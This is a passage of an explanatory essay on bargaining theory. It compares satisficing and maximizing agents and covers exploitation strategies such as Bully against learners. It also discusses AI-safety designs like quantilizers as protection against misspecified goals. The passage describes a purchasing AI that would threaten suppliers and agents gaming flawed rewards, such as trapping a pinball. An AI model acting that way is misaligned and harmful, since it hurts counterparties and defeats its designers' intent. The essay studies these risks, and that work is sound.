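Larrick and Wu's explanation is that people get much better feedback about some mistakes than others. Suppose a used-car seller will accept $1,500, and buyers will pay up to $1,900. Half the buyers guess that her limit is $1,300 and half guess $1,700, so the average guess is right. The buyers who guess $1,300 offer that amount, are refused, and revise their guess to about $1,500. The buyers who guess $1,700 offer that amount and she accepts, so they never find out that they were wrong. The average guess is now $1,600, and the buyers think the bargaining zone is $300 wide instead of $400.

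Nobody told these students to satisfice, so bargainers can misjudge the bargaining zone without being satisficers. Satisficing probably makes the problem worse, though. A buyer who thinks the seller's limit is $1,700 might still try $1,600 if he wants the lowest price he can get, but a satisficer who is content with $1,700 has no reason to.

Larrick and Wu recommend more ambitious first offers, and they think the benefits outweigh the risk of putting the other side off. This advice is for individual bargainers, and it would not increase the surplus if everyone followed it in talks over a price. Harvard's Program on Negotiation notes in *A Worse Deal than You Think?* that the illusion of having won may help a long-term relationship if both sides share it, although people who always believe they got a very good deal will rarely examine their own bargaining skills.

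### Yesterday's threshold

Suppose the buyer with an aspiration of 80 moves his aspiration 10% of the way towards his latest result after every round. He first wants a gain of 20 (100 minus 80). Each round in which he buys nothing gives him a gain of zero, so the gain he wants shrinks by 10%. After seven such rounds, he wants a gain of only 9.6 and will pay 90. The seller who gave up on him after his first refusal misjudged his reservation value, and within seven rounds she is also wrong about his aspiration.

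The buyer's threshold can also move the other way. Suppose he buys from a cheaper supplier at 74 for ten rounds, and then that supplier closes. He has got used to larger gains, so the most he is content to pay has fallen from 80 to about 76. The seller remembers that the buyer was happy with 80 and offers him that price again. The buyer refuses, even though his need for the object and his alternatives are the same as when he last accepted that price.

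A satisficer's limit changes with its past results, which the other side often can't observe. A maximizer's limit also changes, but for reasons an outsider may be able to find out, such as a new competitor or a change in demand.

Experience also corrects aspirations unevenly, much as in Larrick and Wu's explanation. An agent that aims too high lowers its aspiration when it fails, but an agent that aims too low raises its aspiration only if the other side concedes more than it has to.

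### Refusals when nobody has anything to hide

The misunderstandings so far arose because neither side knew the other's limits. Smith and Stacchetti (2005), in *Aspirational Bargaining*, show that two bargainers who know everything about each other can still delay and turn down reasonable offers. In their model, two impatient players divide a pie and get nothing without a deal. Either can make an offer at any moment, and the other must accept or reject it at once. A player's aspiration is the payoff it accurately expects if the talks continue, so it isn't the kind of aspiration level a satisficer uses.

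Suppose that, in one of Smith and Stacchetti's equilibria, Ann and Bill each lose value at a rate of 10% a month while they wait, and a player accepts the offers it gets half of the time. If they start in equal positions, each expects to get 0.414 of the pie, and together they expect to lose the remaining 0.17 to delay.

When Ann makes an offer, she proposes 0.503 for Bill and 0.497 for herself. If he refuses, he can expect 0.503 from further talks, because she has shown that she will go that far, and her own expectation falls to 0.331. Bill is therefore indifferent between accepting and refusing. By making the offer, Ann can expect

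½ × 0.497 + ½ × 0.331 = 0.414.

She expects the same if she waits for Bill to make an offer. He makes one at a random time, at a rate of about 0.47 a month, so an offer of 0.503 from him is worth

0.47/(0.47 + 0.1) × 0.503 = 0.414

to her now. So Ann is indifferent between making an offer and waiting, but she would prefer Bill to speak first, since receiving an offer raises her expectation from 0.414 to 0.503. Bill is in the same position, and the result is a war of attrition over who makes the next offer.

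Smith and Stacchetti prove that the average time to a deal is at least

−log(sum of the two expectations) / (the higher rate of impatience),

which is 1.9 months here. Refused offers also give a bound. If Ann last offered Bill 0.45, Bill last offered Ann 0.4 and both refused, they can expect to need at least another 1.6 months. These refusals tell an observer something about how long the talks will last and nothing about reservation values, which everyone knew were zero from the start. A negotiator who treats every refusal as evidence of a limit would get this wrong even with two perfectly rational bargainers.

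Immediate agreement on any division that gives both players something is also an equilibrium, and Smith and Stacchetti don't predict which equilibrium players will reach, so the model doesn't imply that delay is likely. But its central idea, that an offer raises the other side's aspiration, has some experimental support. According to Smith and Stacchetti, the psychologist Sidney Siegel and the economist Lawrence Fouraker saw this happen in a bargaining experiment published in 1960. A satisficer that adjusts its aspiration to what it is offered could therefore become harder to satisfy after a generous offer.

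### People with high and low targets

Siegel and Fouraker also tested whether people who aim higher get more. They gave some participants in a buyer-seller negotiation a profit goal of $2.10 and others a goal of $6.10. Everyone kept their profit, and those who met their goal could qualify for a second round in which they could double their money. Schneider reports that participants with the high goal made a mean profit of $6.25, and those with the low goal made a median profit of $3.35.

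In a 1994 experiment, Sally Blount White and Margaret Neale had people negotiate over the price of a house. They gave each buyer and seller a reservation price and a target price. According to Schneider, buyers and sellers with ambitious aims did better than those with modest aims. Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner (2020) combined the results of many such studies and confirmed that people with harder goals get better results for themselves. Schneider also advises negotiators to set specific goals, but Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner found no effect of making goals more specific.

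One possible reason high targets help is that people who have them ask for more, and people rarely get more than they ask for. They may also work harder, and Korobkin argues that they bargain more patiently. But when two people negotiate over a price, the other side loses whatever an ambitious bargainer gains. These results are therefore good evidence that people with high targets win a larger share, but no evidence that two ambitious bargainers do better than two modest ones.

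Two ambitious bargainers may also fail to agree. Korobkin argues that people with high aspirations come to see a larger share as fair, and that they may refuse a deal that seems unfair even if it is better for them than no deal. There is some evidence for the second claim. In Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (1992), people negotiated under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. The negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and the more biased they were, the longer the strikes lasted. More background information about the dispute made the bias worse, so telling bargainers more doesn't always help them agree.

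An experimenter's target differs from a satisficer's threshold. In Siegel and Fouraker's experiment, meeting the goal could bring a bonus, so a maximizer would also have tried hard to meet it, and any profit beyond it still counted. Participants with the $2.10 goal made about 60% more than they needed to. A satisficer could have made that much only if the other side had offered it.

People may also settle for less than their target without changing it. Schneider's example of an aspiration is a house seller who hopes for $300,000 but would take $150,000 if that were her best offer. Simon's house seller, by contrast, would reject any price below his aspiration until failure had lowered it. *Bargaining stances and outcomes in buyer seller negotiations* describes an experiment that assigned negotiators different reservation and aspiration prices. The results suggested that negotiators adjust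 even these assigned prices as they talk. They could sometimes reach a deal even when their initial prices left no bargaining zone. An artificial satisficer with a fixed threshold would not adjust in this way.

High targets also affect how people feel about their deals. *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations* (Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler, 2002) reports three experiments comparing negotiators who focused on their target price with negotiators who focused on the worst price they could accept. Those who focused on their target got better deals but were less satisfied with them. In the final experiment, reminding these negotiators after the talks of their worst acceptable price made them more satisfied.

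This is a problem for an agent that learns from its own satisfaction. Schneider describes a car buyer who aims to pay $500 above the dealer's cost and ends up paying $1,000 above it. He may have paid $2,000 less than a buyer with no ambitions, but he is disappointed and may set an easier goal next time, even though he got a good deal. The other buyer is perfectly happy, so he would have no reason to aim higher.

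### Compromises that miss a better deal

Settling early can do more damage when the parties are negotiating several issues, because they may stop before they find out how large the surplus could be. Suppose a buyer and a seller have to agree on a delivery date and a warranty. Fast delivery is worth 60 to the buyer, and slow delivery is worth 20 to the seller. A long warranty is worth 20 to the buyer, and a short one is worth 60 to the seller. A term halfway between the extremes gives each party half the value of its preferred extreme.

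The obvious compromise is to meet halfway on both issues, which gives each agent 40. Combining fast delivery with a short warranty gives each 60. Two satisficers with aspirations of 40 may quickly agree on the halfway deal and lose a third of the available surplus of 120. With aspirations of 50, they would reject the halfway deal and keep looking, and they might find the better one. With aspirations of 65, they would need 130 between them, so no deal could satisfy both.

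In 1975, the psychologists Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis studied how bargainers find such deals. There is later evidence that paying attention to goals helps. In two studies in *Achieving optimal agreements*, Leonardelli, Galinsky and colleagues compared negotiators who concentrated on achieving success with negotiators who concentrated on avoiding failure. Those who concentrated on success paid more attention to their goals, were less likely to settle for a minimally acceptable compromise, and found trades that were better for both sides. However, the negotiators differed in what they concentrated on, so the studies don't show how high an aspiration has to be to have the same effect.

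Talking for longer also seems to help negotiators find joint gains. According to *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, people usually begin a negotiation by assuming that one side can gain only what the other loses. Many learn during the talks that this is wrong, and those who underestimate the possible joint gains do worse. A satisficer that accepts the first adequate offer has little chance to learn this. Hossiep and colleagues found that people realize more of the possible joint gains when more are available, which suggests that they don't always stop at the obvious compromise. Larrick and Wu suspect that negotiators also overestimate how many of the mutually beneficial trades they have found. If so, those who stop too early will seldom notice.

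### Does a large slack make misreading harmless?

One reply is that satisficers can misread each other without harm if their aspirations are low enough, because an offer can then be well off target and still satisfy both sides. If the buyer in the first example had been content with any price up to 95, he would have accepted 90, and the seller's mistake about how he decides would have done no harm.

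How well this works depends on what the bargainers do with the slack they think they have. Suppose the seller is again content to cover her cost of 70, and her guess about the highest price that will satisfy the buyer is off by up to 20 in either direction, with every error equally likely. She makes a single offer, or leaves without making one if she thinks no price above her cost will satisfy him. She could ask for half or all of the slack she believes there is.

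| Actual slack | Talks fail if she asks for half | Talks fail if she asks for all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 88% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 0% | 50% |
| 40 | 0% | 50% |

If she asks for half of the slack, the talks never fail once the slack is as large as her biggest possible error. If she asks for all of it, they fail half of the time however large it is, because any overestimate puts her price above his limit. She could then make a second, lower offer if he hasn't left. So the reply is sound for bargainers who leave each other some of the slack, but much weaker for those who try to take it all.

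It also applies only to failed talks. In the example with the delivery date and the warranty, aspirations of 40 leave a slack of 40, and the halfway compromise wastes all of it. Raising both aspirations to 50 cuts the slack to 20 but rules out that compromise. Lower aspirations make two satisficers less likely to walk away from a good deal by mistake, but more likely to accept a poor one before they find anything better.

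## What does a satisficer lose when it meets a maximizer?

When two satisficers misjudge each other, both lose. A maximizer that judges a satisficer correctly can profit from it. The satisficer may then reach more agreements than another maximizer would, but on worse terms.

### An honest buyer and a seller who knows it

Suppose the buyer in Chatterjee and Samuelson's split-the-difference game is a satisficer with a margin of zero. Any price up to his value v is good enough for him, so he bids v. The seller, whose value is c, is a maximizer and knows the buyer's bidding rule.

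If she raises her ask a by a tiny amount, she loses the sales to buyers whose value is about a, each worth a − c to her. On all her other sales, to buyers with values between a and 1, the price rises by half the increase. The two effects balance when

a − c = (1 − a)/2, so a = 2c/3 + 1/3.

For example, a seller with c = 0.4 asks 0.6. If the buyer's value is 0.7, they trade at 0.65, and she gains 0.25 while he gains 0.05. If she had been honest too, they would have traded at 0.55 and gained 0.15 each.

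A seller with value c finds a buyer with probability 2(1 − c)/3 and gains (1 − c)/2 per sale on average, so her expected gain is (1 − c)²/3. The buyer gains (1 − c)/6 per sale on average, so his expected gain is (1 − c)²/9. Averaging over all values of c gives the seller 1/9 and the buyer 1/27. The game is symmetric, so an honest seller also gets only 1/27 on average against a buyer who maximizes.

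| | Honest seller | Maximizing seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest buyer** | 1/12 each (0.083) | Buyer 1/27 (0.037), seller 1/9 (0.111) |
| **Maximizing buyer** | Buyer 1/9 (0.111), seller 1/27 (0.037) | 9/128 each (0.070) |

Choosing a disposition in this game is a prisoner's dilemma. Against an honest partner, a party gets 0.111 by maximizing and 0.083 by being honest. Against a maximizer, it gets 0.070 by maximizing and 0.037 by being honest. Both parties would still do better if both were honest than if both maximized.

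The mixed pair trades 33% of the time and loses 11% of the possible surplus, while two maximizers trade 28% of the time and lose 16%. The pair as a whole is better off with an honest buyer, but the maximizer takes three-quarters of the surplus they gain.

### If the maximizer can't tell

These figures assume that the maximizer recognizes the satisficer. If the seller instead takes the honest buyer for another maximizer, she asks 2c/3 + 1/4, or c if that is higher. The buyer can then expect 0.052 and the seller 0.107. Being recognized therefore lowers his expected gain by 0.015, but recognizing him raises hers by only about 0.004. She wouldn't bother to find out how he bargains if doing so cost her more than that. Even unrecognized, he would do worse than a maximizer in his place, who could expect 0.070.

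A seller may also know that some buyers are honest without knowing which. Possajennikov and Saran (2023), in *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*, studied this case with a seller whose cost is 10 or 70 and a buyer whose value is 30 or 90. Without honest traders, there is one equilibrium in which every worthwhile trade happens. The low-cost seller and the low-value buyer both name 30, and the high-cost seller and the high-value buyer both name 70. The low-value buyer gains nothing from trading at 30, so if even a few sellers honestly ask 10, he does better to bid 10 and give up the trades at 30, and the fully efficient equilibrium disappears.

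In theory, then, a few honest traders can make everyone else bargain harder and reduce the number of deals. Possajennikov and Saran tested this by sometimes pairing people with a computer that always named its true value. Participants knew this might happen, but didn't shade their prices more than those who only met other people. Efficiency didn't fall, and in some settings it rose because the computers were easy to trade with. People mostly repeated what had worked before and adjusted gradually towards better replies. This suggests that ordinary bargainers exploit honesty less than the theory predicts, though it is weak evidence about an opponent that can calculate its best reply.

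Saran (2011), in *Bilateral trading with naive traders*, showed that the designer of a trading procedure can also exploit honest traders, by taking money from them to subsidize extra trades between strategic ones. This is one way to fund the subsidy that efficient trade requires under Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. The most efficient procedure takes as much as possible from the honest traders, so some of them may end up worse off than if they had made no deal.

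### An agent that wants only 0.4

Suppose a satiable agent, which maximizes only until it has enough, wants 0.4 of a pie of size 1, and its partner's utility equals the partner's own share. The agent's share depends on how they bargain. Economists often use one of two rules that apply a few general principles to select a division.

The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two agents' gains, which is x(1 − x) if the satiable agent gets a share x of at most 0.4. This product rises as x increases to 0.4. Beyond that, the satiable agent's utility stays at 0.4 while its partner's falls, so the product falls too. The satiable agent therefore gets the full 0.4 it wanted.

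The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get from any deal. For the satiable agent that is 0.4, and for its partner it is the whole pie. The shares must therefore satisfy

x/0.4 = 1 − x, so x = 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.286.

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each party gets about 71% of its best outcome, so the satiable agent gets about 0.286 instead of the 0.4 it wanted, and its partner gets about 0.714. The agent has to give up the same proportion of its modest wish as its partner gives up of a larger one. If the agent had wanted 0.6, it would have got 0.375 under this solution and 0.5 under the Nash solution, the same Nash share as an agent that wanted everything.

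The satiable agent would accept even a final offer of 0.01, which a satisficer with an aspiration of 0.4 would reject. Modest wants therefore don't protect an agent that is willing to accept less than it wants.

### Does caution make a weak bargainer?

A satiable agent is also an extreme case of *risk aversion*, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble that pays the same on average. It prefers a sure 0.4 to an even chance of 0.8 or nothing, because it gains nothing from the extra 0.4. A well-known result in bargaining theory is that risk-averse bargainers usually get less. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, trace this result to work around 1980 by Alvin Roth and by Roth with Richard Kihlstrom and David Schmeidler. Under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a bargainer who is more averse than another to every gamble gets less than the other would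 against the same opponent.

If Ann's utility is the square root of her share and Bill's is his share, the Nash solution gives Ann a third of the pie and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her 0.38 of it. If she had the same utility function as Bill, she would get half under either rule.

Rausser and Simon argue that the result is fragile. Under the Nash solution, a bargainer is weaker if it is averse to gambles with bad outcomes, above all a breakdown of the talks. Aversion to gambles among good outcomes makes no difference. This is why the satiable agent lost nothing under that solution by wanting only 0.6. It was unwilling to gamble for more than 0.6, but it valued smaller shares as a greedier agent would. They also prove that one bargainer can be more risk-averse than another about all gambles except those that might end in a breakdown or something almost as bad, and still be the tougher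 of the two.

The result can also reverse if the deal is risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement. Suppose a joint venture has an even chance of costing Ann 1 or earning her some amount. If she cares only about the average, she needs to earn at least 1 when it succeeds. If a loss hurts her twice as much as an equal gain pleases her, she needs at least 2, so her partner has to offer better terms to get her to take part.

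Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, question whether risk aversion itself affects the outcome of bargaining. When two people agree on how to divide a dollar, the outcome involves no risk, yet in standard theory it depends on their attitudes to risk. One explanation is that each fears the other might walk out, but Nash's model doesn't include the probability of this. Standard theory also uses the same curve to describe how much a person dislikes risk and how quickly extra money loses its value to them.

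Volij and Winter used a theory by Menahem Yaari that separates disliking risk from having little use for further gains. Under this theory, changes in risk aversion between risk-averse bargainers have no effect on the Nash division. Between bargainers who like risk, the one who becomes more cautious gets a larger share, the opposite of the usual result. Making an AI system avoid gambles therefore doesn't necessarily make it a weak bargainer. Much depends on whether it avoids them because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for further gains.

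### Whose loss is it?

A satiable agent that wants 0.4 and gets it has lost nothing by its own standards, even if its partner takes the remaining 0.6. Whether anyone else has lost depends on what its *principal*, the person or organization it bargains for, wanted.

Suppose a clinic with 400 patients sends an agent to negotiate over 1,000 doses of a medicine. If each patient needs one dose and the clinic can't use any more, an agent that stops at 400 has done its job. If the same agent made the same deal for a trading company that could resell extra doses, the company would get 100 fewer than in an equal split. The agent's goal matches the clinic's but not the company's. If the clinic's talks followed the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the agent would get about 286 doses. It would then miss its own target, and 114 patients would go without.

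The honest buyer has a margin of zero, so he is content even when there is no deal. A buyer with a margin of 0.1 wants a gain of at least 0.1. He gets it 32% of the time against a seller with the same margin, but 27% of the time against a maximizer who knows his margin, because she asks for more. By his own standard, he does slightly worse against the maximizer. A principal who counts all the money sees his average gain fall from 0.075 to 0.054, a drop of more than a quarter.

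A principal who checks only how often the agent meets its target will miss most of this loss. The agent's success rate falls by five percentage points, and every deal it makes looks satisfactory.

### Bullying a learner

In the cases so far, the maximizer has known the satisficer's threshold or preferences from the start. If the other side learns from experience, a maximizer can also change what that side will accept.

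Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, described a simple strategy called *Bully*. An agent using it works out how its partner would best reply to each action the agent could take, then picks the action that gives it the highest payoff given that reply and repeats it forever. The agent needs to know both sides' payoffs, but it doesn't need to observe what the partner does.

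Bully does best in the game of *chicken*. If both players give way, each gets 3. If only one gives way, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. If both hold firm, each gets 1. Bully always holds firm, so the partner's best reply is to give way. Against Q-learners, Bully averaged about 3.37, short of 3.5 mainly because the learners still occasionally tried other actions. Two Q-learners with no memory of past moves averaged about 2.45 against each other.

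Bully can push a satisficer with a moving aspiration into the same position. Suppose the satisficer starts with an aspiration of 3.5, moves it 1% of the way towards each new payoff, and tosses a coin for its next action when dissatisfied. Against Bully it gets 1.5 or 1 each round, so its aspiration falls, dropping below 1.5 after about 220 rounds. The next time the satisficer gives way, it is satisfied and keeps giving way from then on. With another satisficer like itself, it would have been earning 3 a round after about 50 rounds.

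Bully also loses out while the satisficer is still searching. It averages 2.25 a round during the search, and it doesn't catch up with what a second satisficer would have earned in its place until about round 450. A satisficer whose aspirations move slowly is therefore worth bullying only in a long relationship. Napel similarly found that players with slower aspirations earned more. Two Bullies do worst of all, because both hold firm forever and earn 1 a round.

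A player that commits to one action, as Bully does, doesn't always harm its partner. In one of Littman and Stone's games, the players mainly need to match each other's choices, and both do best if they cooperate. Two memoryless Q-learners averaged only 1.43 out of a possible 3, while Bully cooperated until the learner followed and averaged 2.85. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully always defected, the learner learned to defect too, and Bully averaged only 1.2. *Godfather*, a strategy that offers cooperation and punishes refusal, did much better there, averaging 2.95 against Q-learners that remembered their own last move. Bullying works best in games like chicken, where the other side's best reply to a firm opponent is to give way.

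### How much can an optimizer extract?

Economists and computer scientists compare an optimizer's earnings with its *Stackelberg value*, the most it could earn on average by announcing a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the other side give its best reply. A *no-regret* learner does about as well over a long game as it could have done by always playing the single action that turned out best. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, an optimizer can earn almost its Stackelberg value against any such learner. Against some common types, it can earn more than that value.

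For example, in the game below, an optimizer can be generous or tough and a learner has three options. The optimizer's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Tough** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to be tough while the learner plays C. But if it announced it would be tough more than half the time, the learner's best reply would be B, so the optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0.

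Now suppose the learner sees the payoff every option would have given and always plays the one with the highest total so far. The optimizer is generous for 50 rounds and tough for the next 50. At first, the learner plays A, whose total rises to 5. Once the optimizer turns tough, A soon loses its lead. B would now be the best reply, but its total has fallen to −50 and takes the rest of the game to recover. So the learner plays C for about 45 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each, averaging about 0.9 per round over the whole game.

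The learner ends with a total of about 0. It has no regret in the sense that no single option would have earned it more, yet it would have earned about 45 more by playing B whenever it played C. A *no-swap-regret* learner also checks, for each option, whether another would have done better in the rounds when it used that option. Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can't earn noticeably more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner. The same limit holds against an ordinary no-regret learner if the learner has only two options, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that a standard method turns any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one, so designers can add this protection.

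A satisficer doesn't have these guarantees. Once satisfied, it stops comparing its action with others, so it may settle on one that is far from its best reply. It can also keep giving a little forever to a group that gives nothing back, as Stimpson and Goodrich's agents sometimes do.

Fully exploiting a learner also takes knowledge and computation. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the optimizer relies on advice about which algorithm the learner uses. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that finding the best way to exploit a known learner can be computationally hard, because each move changes how the learner will respond later. Bully needs neither the advice nor the heavy computation, so the difficulty of full exploitation isn't enough to protect a satisficer.

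### A maximizer that thinks one round ahead

*When Aspiring and Rational Agents Strive to Coordinate* (Roy, 2000) pairs a *myopic* optimizer with a satisficer whose aspirations change over time. The optimizer picks its best reply for the current round and ignores the future, including how its choice might change its partner's behaviour. They repeatedly play a game in which both prefer the same outcome. For example, each chooses High or Low, and they get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing Low is an equilibrium, so two myopic optimizers could keep choosing Low indefinitely.

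Roy showed that if neither player makes mistakes, the pair ends up at either High or Low. If only the satisficer makes occasional mistakes, they always end up coordinating on High, however fast its aspiration moves. If only the optimizer makes occasional mistakes, they play High most of the time in the long run if the satisficer's aspiration moves fast enough.

In a simplified version, the satisficer's mistakes can help both agents. Suppose the maximizer replies to the satisficer's last move, and they are stuck at Low. If the satisficer plays High by mistake and happens to repeat it, the maximizer follows, and both get 2. Once the satisficer is used to getting 2, Low no longer satisfies it, so if they slip back to Low, it searches until they return to High. Its dissatisfaction helps the maximizer too, and neither exploits the other.

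This depends on the satisficer and the maximizer having the same interests. Dziubiński and Roy (2007), in *Endogenous selection of aspiring and rational rules in coordination games*, point out that the prisoner's dilemma is different, because a myopic optimizer can defect without knowing anything about its partner. It will never join the satisficer in cooperating.

### What limits the damage

The honest buyer did badly because any price up to his value satisfied him. If he instead insists on a margin m by bidding v − m, and the maximizing seller knows m, her best ask becomes (1 − m + 2c)/3, which falls as his margin grows.

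| Buyer's margin | Buyer's expected gain from a maximizer | Maximizer's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain from a satisficer with the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.111 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.042 |

The best fixed margin against this seller is 0.25. With it, the satisficer gets more than the maximizing seller does, and nearly as much as a maximizer would in his place. But the two gain only 0.109 in total, compared with 0.148 when his margin was zero. He also gets only half as much from another satisficer as an honest buyer would. Insisting on a margin therefore protects a satisficer from exploitation but prevents some of the agreements that made satisficing attractive.

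A satisficer loses less by having a floor when there is no doubt that a deal is possible. Suppose a maximizer knows that a satisficer will refuse anything below 0.4 of a pie. It offers 0.4, and the satisficer accepts with no delay or risk of a breakdown. In the example of Abreu and Gul's war of attrition in which Ann and Bill each demand 0.6, each also expects only 0.4. The satisficer does no worse than they do, and its partner gets 0.6.

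A satisficer can get more than the minimum it would accept because the maximizer wants to close the deal. Suppose the maximizer can make one final offer and knows only that the satisficer's aspiration is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. Offering 0.4 would leave the maximizer 0.6 but fail half the time, for an expected value of 0.3. Offering 0.5 always succeeds and leaves the maximizer 0.5. The maximizer therefore offers 0.5, and a satisficer that would have accepted 0.4 gets an equal share. The satisficer can lose this advantage if it reveals its aspiration, for example by accepting 0.4 in an earlier negotiation.

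In a lasting relationship, a party can also threaten to leave. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who repeatedly choose restaurants and decorate a home together. If Bob always presses for what suits him, Alice will eventually notice and can end the relationship, so pressing too hard is against his interests. But if Alice is satisfied with every choice Bob makes, he has no reason to fear that she will leave.

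## How would quantilizers and aspiration-based agents bargain?

AI safety researchers developed mild optimizers for cases where a system's designers have given it the wrong goal. Suppose a company tells a purchasing agent to get the lowest price and forgets to add that it shouldn't threaten to ruin its suppliers. A maximizer would make the threat if that lowered the price. Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents are two designs meant to limit the harm from such mistakes. Their designers weren't trying to help agents reach agreement, so any benefit in bargaining would be a side effect.

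### Sampling from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes it as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer. The designer chooses a fraction q and a base distribution of actions, such as what human negotiators do in a given situation. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the distribution. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how common each is in the distribution.

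Suppose 60% of people would accept a certain offer, 30% would ask for slightly more, 9.9% would make a hardball demand and 0.1% would make a threat. If the threat has the highest expected utility and the hardball demand comes next, these two make up the best 10% of responses. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore makes the threat 1% of the time and the hardball demand 99% of the time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the proof of Taylor's guarantee. If D(a) is the probability of an action a in the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

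A quantilizer chooses action a with probability D(a)/q if a is clearly in the best fraction q of the base distribution D, 0 if it is clearly outside, and something in between if it is on the border.

So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Now suppose each action does some harm that the utility function leaves out, and that this harm is never negative. The expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. If the threat does 100 units of harm and nothing else does any, human negotiators cause 0.1 units on average, the quantilizer causes 1, and a maximizer that always makes the threat causes 100.

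The limit is also the best possible in one sense, because a method that made any action more than 1/q times as likely would raise the expected harm by a factor of more than 1/q if that action carried all the hidden harm.

The guarantee limits rare behaviour much more than common behaviour. If people make a threat once in 1,000 negotiations, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it at most once in 100. But if people make a hardball demand in 10% of negotiations, the quantilizer can make it in all of its own.

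### The base distribution supplies the caution

Tolerance doesn't direct a near-maximizer towards low-risk demands, and quantilizing doesn't necessarily do so either. In the earlier example of a state threatening its neighbour, the maximizer demanded 0.075 more than its expected share and faced a 37.5% risk of a fight. Suppose ordinary states make demands spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, which gives an average risk of 25%. The best tenth of these demands lies between 0.07 and 0.08, so a 0.1-quantilizer also faces an average risk of 37.5%. The guarantee allows up to ten times the ordinary risk, which would exceed 100% here, so it doesn't restrict the quantilizer.

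If ordinary states never demand more than 0.04, the same quantilizer picks a demand between 0.036 and 0.04. The average risk is then 19%, about half the maximizer's but nearly twice the ordinary 10%. The quantilizer is cautious because the ordinary states it imitates are, so one that imitates reckless negotiators will be reckless too. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

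Hidden benefits cause another problem. Suppose half of human negotiators make a small concession that earns goodwill, but the utility function counts only the price. The concession ranks near the bottom, so the quantilizer never makes it and loses the goodwill. Carey shows that if an action can have a hidden benefit of up to c, the guarantee weakens by up to (1 − q)c/q, or 9c when q is 0.1. If there is no limit on hidden benefits or hidden costs, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. This matters more for partners who will meet again, because goodwill may be worth more than the deal itself in a long relationship.

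Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, none of which included another agent to bargain with. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. In another, a pinball game, a learner could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned from human demonstrations, and in all three tasks they did better by the true measure than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two.

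### Opponents that know how the agent chooses

The guarantee compares two ways of acting in the same environment. In a negotiation, the environment includes an opponent that can change its behaviour once it knows how the agent chooses.

Suppose sellers can put a clause in a contract that costs the buyer's client 1, and the buyer's utility function leaves out this cost. When human buyers see the clause, 20% sign and the rest walk away. Sellers therefore include it in only 1% of contracts, and the average cost is 0.002. A 0.1-quantilizer always signs, because signing has higher utility than walking away and more than a tenth of human buyers do it. If sellers don't change their behaviour, the average cost rises to 0.01, which is five times the human figure and within the tenfold limit. Once sellers learn that the agent always signs, they can put the clause in every contract. The average cost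 is then 1, which is 500 times the human figure.

In the ultimatum game, the risk of refusal gives proposers a reason to be generous. A 0.1-quantilizer that counts only money accepts any offer that at least a tenth of people would accept, so a proposer who knows this can offer it much less.

The guarantee still holds if the opponent responds only to what the agent does. Suppose each action is a complete plan for the negotiation, and the opponent reacts to the plan without knowing how the agent picked it. The plan then has the same consequences whether a person or a quantilizer follows it. But an AI system's opponents may well know how it chooses, for example because they have negotiated with many copies of it.

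A quantilizer can also meet another quantilizer, for example in Nash's demand game, where incompatible demands leave both with nothing. Suppose ordinary people demand 0.4 of the pie in 90% of cases and 0.6 in the other 10%. Against such people, a demand of 0.6 is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 on average, and a demand of 0.4 is worth 0.4. Quantilizers that rank their demands by how well they do against people would get these results:

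| q | How often it demands 0.6 | Average share against people | Talks that fail against its own kind | Average share against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 10% | 0.41 | 1% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.43 | 4% | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.47 | 25% | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.54 | 100% | 0 |

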